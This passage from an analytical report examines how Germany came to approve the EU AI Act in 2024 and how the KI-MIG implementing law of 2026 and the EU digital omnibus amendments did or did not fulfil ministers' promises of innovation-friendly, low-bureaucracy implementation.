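In the same weeks, the FDP forced Germany to abstain on another major EU law, the supply chain directive, which makes large companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The same coalition, under the same rules, reached opposite results on the two laws.

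In May 2024, the German government told Die Linke that it had approved the AI Act because it considered the law balanced overall and good for trustworthy AI "made in Europe". It attributed its abstention on the supply chain directive to disagreement among its members, but they had also disagreed about the AI Act until 30 January. The government's answer does not explain why the FDP gave up its objections to the AI Act but kept its objections to the directive.

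Bertuzzi wrote that Wissing stood alone against his coalition partners and "had to drop his reservations". The other reports agree that he was isolated, but isolation alone cannot explain why Germany approved the AI Act and not the supply chain directive. The FDP also stood alone against the SPD and the Greens on that directive, and a single governing party is enough to force an abstention.

Wissing's position within his own party was probably more important. Buschmann, whose ministry shared the lead on the AI Act, called the day of the vote "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe", according to BMWK. An abstention would have meant that Wissing was disowning a result that Buschmann, a fellow FDP minister, had helped to negotiate. The supply chain directive did not create this conflict, because the labour ministry under the SPD's Hubertus Heil led on it and Buschmann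 publicly opposed it.

This explanation fits both votes and relies on roles that are on record, but it is an inference, because no minister has publicly described how the FDP settled the matter. Four sources told Ersen and colleagues that the FDP had dropped its objections, which implies that resistance within the party had extended beyond Wissing's ministry.

Business interests probably also pushed the government to consent. The FDP presents itself as the party of business, and it could oppose the supply chain directive with the support of the main German employers' and industry associations. But on the AI Act, the companies it wanted to protect were asking it to agree. When the government's decision became known, Bitkom (2024), the association of the German digital industry, said approval could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed.

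But that support was weak. On the day of the vote, Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel said the Act in its current form would "hardly provide more legal certainty", according to Euro Security's *Implementation of the AI Act will decide Europe’s chances with AI* (2024). The two statements are compatible if legal certainty depended mainly on how the authorities would apply the law, which Bitkom stressed both times. But they show that business feared the consequences of the Act failing more than it valued the text.

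Wissing later used a similar argument. After the Act entered into force in August 2024, he told the German Press Agency, in an interview published in Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". In 2023 he had still thought the Act's failure would be less serious than a bad law. He changed course just after the appeals of 26 and 27 January, which may have persuaded him. He may equally have adopted the argument afterwards to justify a decision that others had forced on him.

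No available evidence suggests that the FDP yielded on the AI Act in exchange for getting its way on the supply chain directive, although the timing would also fit such a trade. Die Linke asked about a different bargain, in which Germany would have rejected the EU's packaging regulation and Italy the supply chain directive in return. The German government denied any such arrangement with Italy. Its denial did not mention the AI Act or deals within the coalition, so it is not evidence for or against a trade between the coalition parties. The FDP had separate reasons for its two positions, and these can explain both votes without a trade.

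## What innovation-friendly implementation meant and what came of it

Wissing, Habeck and Buschmann each made a promise about how Germany would apply the AI Act. On 30 January 2024, Wissing said Germany would use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation", Bloomberg reported. He said he had campaigned "until the very end" for more innovation-friendly rules, so implementation was a second chance to get some of what he had failed to get into the text.

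Three days later, Habeck promised companies legal certainty and structures that were "lean and free from red tape", according to BMWK. Buschmann promised no relief, but said it was necessary to keep monitoring and evaluating developments in AI to preserve the balance between innovation and protection from risks.

In spring 2024, Die Linke asked the German government whether it still had concerns about the Act and which opening clauses (provisions that let member states adopt their own rules) it would use to resolve them. The government replied in May that an efficient, innovation-friendly implementation with little bureaucracy was now important, but it did not name any concerns or opening clauses.

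On 30 January, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, had said that legal certainty depended above all on how the rules were interpreted and applied in Brussels and Germany. He wanted the authorities to weigh the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, and said the Act could succeed only if companies could still develop and use AI successfully in Europe. The ministers had attached no date, measure or figure to their promises of innovation-friendly implementation.

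### What an EU regulation leaves to member states

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas national parliaments have to turn a directive into national law. Germany therefore cannot soften a duty in the AI Act or exempt a company from it. The requirements for AI systems follow from the regulation itself, and the member states build the supervision and enforcement, as the law firm overview Heuking's *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026) explains. That left Germany with these options:

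- It could choose which authorities supervise companies, and whether to create a new one or use those it already had.
- It had to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, but could decide who would run it.
- It could set procedures and some penalties. The Act fixes the maximum fines for the main offences and leaves other breaches, and fines for public bodies, largely to the states.
- It could adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification.
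- It could try to influence the Commission's guidelines and the technical standards that spell out the Act's general requirements.
- It could press the EU to amend the Act.

Authorities, sandboxes and procedures affect how much effort compliance takes, but not what a company has to do. Stricter biometric rules would add duties. Germany could reduce companies' duties under the Act only at EU level, where it needed the support of other governments or the Commission.

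Wissing's "maximum scope" was therefore small in national law. Germany could let a medical device manufacturer deal with one supervisor instead of two, but the manufacturer would still have to follow two sets of rules.

### The missed deadline

Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, as the German government noted in its bill. The traffic-light coalition broke up nine months before that deadline. On 7 November 2024, the KI Bundesverband warned against delaying urgent legislation indefinitely and letting Germany's digital policy come to a standstill. The association did not mention the AI Act, but the law implementing it was among the projects that were delayed.

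The next government, under Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU, created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung). The ministry's first draft of the implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), appeared in September 2025, about six weeks after the deadline. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

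The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's 16 state governments, let it pass on 10 July. The chamber decided not to call the mediation committee, where it could have sought changes (Land Berlin, *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin*, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July, nearly a year after the deadline of 2 August 2025.

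The early election explains only part of this delay. The new ministry took five months to get from its own draft to a cabinet decision, and Parliament took another five. Meanwhile, the Act's bans had applied since February 2025, and Germany had no law designating who would enforce them. The gap mattered less for general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises their providers. For other companies, it undermined the legal certainty that Habeck had promised.

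### Who supervises AI in Germany

The core of the new law is the KI-MIG, an act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. Its text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to someone else, but the law assigns a good many:

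| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most systems, such as software for selecting job applicants | Federal Network Agency |
| AI in products under listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices or toys | The authority already in charge of the product |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as credit scoring by a bank | Generally BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
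| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| AI that public bodies of the states and municipalities provide or use | Authorities under state law |
| AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Generally authorities under state law |

The agency is also the national contact point and forwards complaints about breaches of the Act to the responsible authority. A new centre within the agency advises the other authorities on difficult AI questions and tries to keep their interpretations consistent.

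The Bundesrat had criticised this division in March. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains the Bundesrat's objections and the government's answers. The states wanted the agency to supervise AI in products too, because otherwise the federal government and the states would both have to build the same expertise. The government replied that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device that contains it. It also argued that companies should keep dealing with the authority they already know, which the affected industries had widely asked for.

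The government and the states both said they were avoiding duplication. The government wanted companies to avoid a second supervisor, while the states didn't want to need a second group of AI specialists. Of anything in German law, the government's choice comes closest to fulfilling Wissing's promise on double regulation. Manufacturers still have to follow both the AI Act and the older product law, but they deal with one authority for both.

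The arrangement works less well for organisations that use AI for several purposes. BaFin supervises a bank's credit scoring, but the Federal Network Agency supervises the same bank's recruitment software. The Bundesrat feared it would constantly be unclear which authority was responsible. The government expected most cases to be clear and borderline cases to be settled quickly.

The states jointly develop software for their tax offices, and the Bundesrat warned that up to 16 authorities might have to assess the same program. It proposed that an assessment in the state that developed the program should count for all the others. The government promised to examine this, but the final law does not include it. The law also omits the states' proposal to let them transfer their supervision to a federal authority by treaty.

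The government argued that the constitution was an obstacle to central supervision because it largely prohibits the federal government and the states from administering matters jointly. The agency's centre can therefore advise state authorities but cannot decide for them. The government conceded that differing assessments of the same system could create legal uncertainty and relied on close coordination to prevent this.

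The government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about the cost to the states. The government estimated a one-off cost of €28,000 for all the states and their municipalities, and an annual cost of about €33.1 million. It extrapolated these figures from a survey of states that carry out 76.5% of all state market surveillance. The Bundesrat considered the one-off figure unrealistic and said the survey's deadlines had been too short for valid estimates.

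Habeck's promise of lean structures therefore came true mainly for companies with one kind of product. A firm that sells software to public bodies in several states may face several authorities with different views. How quickly any of them can act depends on staff. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the agency's central role but called for capable supervisory authorities to be built up quickly.

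### Sandboxes, tests and advice

Germany claimed credit in 2024 for proposing the Act's rules on sandboxes. Its own law, the KI-MIG, provides for the Act's minimum of one sandbox, which the Federal Network Agency runs, and allows other authorities to open more. The Act gives small companies and start-ups priority access, which the KI-MIG also extends, under certain conditions, to universities, their spin-offs and research institutions.

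The Bundesrat welcomed the sandbox but pointed out that the bill provided no technical infrastructure for training and testing AI systems. The government replied that it had calculated the funds the agency would need. A sandbox without computing capacity can still help a company understand the rules, but it is less useful to a start-up that cannot afford to develop its system elsewhere.

Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a test plan, and if the supervisor does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the test as approved. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) praised this as a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation. The AI Act already contains the 30-day rule but lets national law decide whether silence counts as approval, and Germany chose to count it. Amendments by the Bundestag's digital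 committee then extended the rule to AI in products under the listed EU safety laws.

This is the most concrete relief in the law. An overworked authority can no longer delay a test by failing to respond, but a test may go ahead without anyone having examined it. The Act's other conditions for such tests still apply.

The law offers less help to companies that are unsure whether the Act covers them. It expressly provides only public bodies with individual advice on whether a system counts as AI or as high-risk, and the ministry responsible for them must cover the cost. For companies, it mentions general information, guidance and training.

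Section 19 partly matches Buschmann's promise of continued review. It requires the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The second evaluation must examine whether implementation has been innovation-friendly, low in bureaucracy and effective, and include the views of companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. Buschmann had spoken of reviewing how AI develops and whether the rules still strike the right balance, but the German evaluations cover only the authorities and how they apply the rules.

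### What the digital omnibus changed

The larger changes came from Brussels. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split off the AI part and fast-tracked it so that new deadlines would take effect before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

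Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, six days before the old deadline.

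The omnibus mainly gives companies more time. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies were worried about the original date because too few technical standards and guidelines were ready. Brantner had told the Bundestag in December 2023 that much of the work now lay with the standards bodies, and their delay became a reason to change the law.

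Other amendments give companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, but also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The omnibus also bans AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

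German industry gained most from the change for machinery. Under the May deal, manufacturers no longer face overlapping safety rules for AI in machines, according to the EU's announcement. The omnibus therefore amends the EU's Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act, as its full title shows (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### What Germany asked for

In December 2025, the Bundesrat called for a review of the EU's AI rules. According to the government's reply of 21 April 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026), Germany was seeking in the omnibus negotiations to avoid double regulation in industries that already had strict rules, especially for German manufacturers that develop AI for their own sector. The government wanted companies to prove compliance, where possible, through the procedures they already used under product law. It feared that bottlenecks would otherwise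 form at the notified bodies, the independent organisations that test and certify products.

Its other requests went beyond industrial products:

- It wanted the EU to clarify and remove certain uses on the Act's list of high-risk applications.
- It proposed clearer wording for central terms, including "provider", the Act's word for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market.
- It asked for the guidelines on the definition of AI to exclude simple statistical models such as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.
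- It wanted national authorities, not the AI Office, to remain in charge of AI used by security agencies.
- It wanted to delete the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights that Article 27 requires from public bodies and some companies before they use certain high-risk systems.

The machinery exemption closely matches the first aim. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes it to lobbying by Chancellor Merz. A wiki is weak evidence of his role in the negotiations, but the government's reply confirms that Germany was pressing for such relief.

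Medical devices did not get the same treatment, although Wissing's ministry had wanted them outside the Act in January 2024. The government was still asking for a correction to the definition of AI in April 2026, more than two years after Slovakia had asked for clarification in its statement on the vote.

### How much goes back to the promises of 2024

The FDP and the Greens, whose ministers had made the promises, were not in the government that implemented the Act. In April 2026, that government still told the Bundesrat that it wanted an innovation-friendly implementation with little bureaucracy, almost the same phrase as in May 2024. When the Bundestag passed the law, it welcomed that aim in a resolution printed with the law, and section 19 made the phrase a standard for the later evaluation.

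The CDU/CSU had its own reasons for wanting less bureaucracy, so the shared wording does not prove that the new government was keeping its predecessor's promise. Thomas Jarzombek, who had criticised the December 2023 deal as an opposition politician, was parliamentary state secretary in the new digital ministry when he signed the letter with the government's reply in April 2026.

Any German government would have had to name authorities and open a sandbox, because the Act requires both. The Merz government chose to keep existing product supervisors and to let silence count as approval, though both choices fit what Habeck and Wissing had promised. The machinery exemption also came later, and only when the EU changed the Act. Wissing had promised to use the scope the Act already allowed, and he probably promised more than that scope could deliver.

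### Whether lighter rules weaken protection

The government maintains that its proposals simplify the rules without reducing the level of protection. That is plausible for machinery if the machinery rules cover the same dangers, but harder to defend for Article 27. The government considers the data protection assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sufficient, and said in April that the European Parliament largely agreed. The two assessments overlap, and the Act lets one complement the other. But a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while Article 27 also requires the organisation to set out which groups a system may harm and what it will do if that happens. The German law of July 2026 still provides for fines of up to €50,000 for failing to carry out the Article 27 assessment as the 2024 version of the Act requires, but public bodies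 are exempt from fines for any breach of the Act.

The Bundesrat raised a different concern, doubting that the chamber supervising AI in policing, migration, justice and elections was eligible to do so. The Act reserves this task for data protection authorities or bodies that meet the independence requirements of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The Bundesrat warned of infringement proceedings against Germany. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the requirements because it acted completely independently.

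The chamber's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency, which must also promote AI innovation. The law forbids the chamber from taking instructions, but involving the data protection authorities, as the Bundesrat suggested, would have answered doubts about its independence more convincingly.

The chamber also has no power to check whether the police met the conditions for using facial recognition in a particular case, including the approval rules for retrospective searches that Hahn had criticised. Other bodies, such as the courts, must check this. The KI-MIG contains none of the stricter national limits on biometric identification that several coalition politicians had supported in 2024. However, it extends the protection of Germany's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

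For most people, the delay of the high-risk rules matters more than any of these details. Job applicants ranked by an AI system will have to wait until December 2027 for protection that was due in August 2026. The delay removes no safeguards from the Act, and the rules might have protected people poorly if they had applied on time, because companies still lack the standards they need to follow them.
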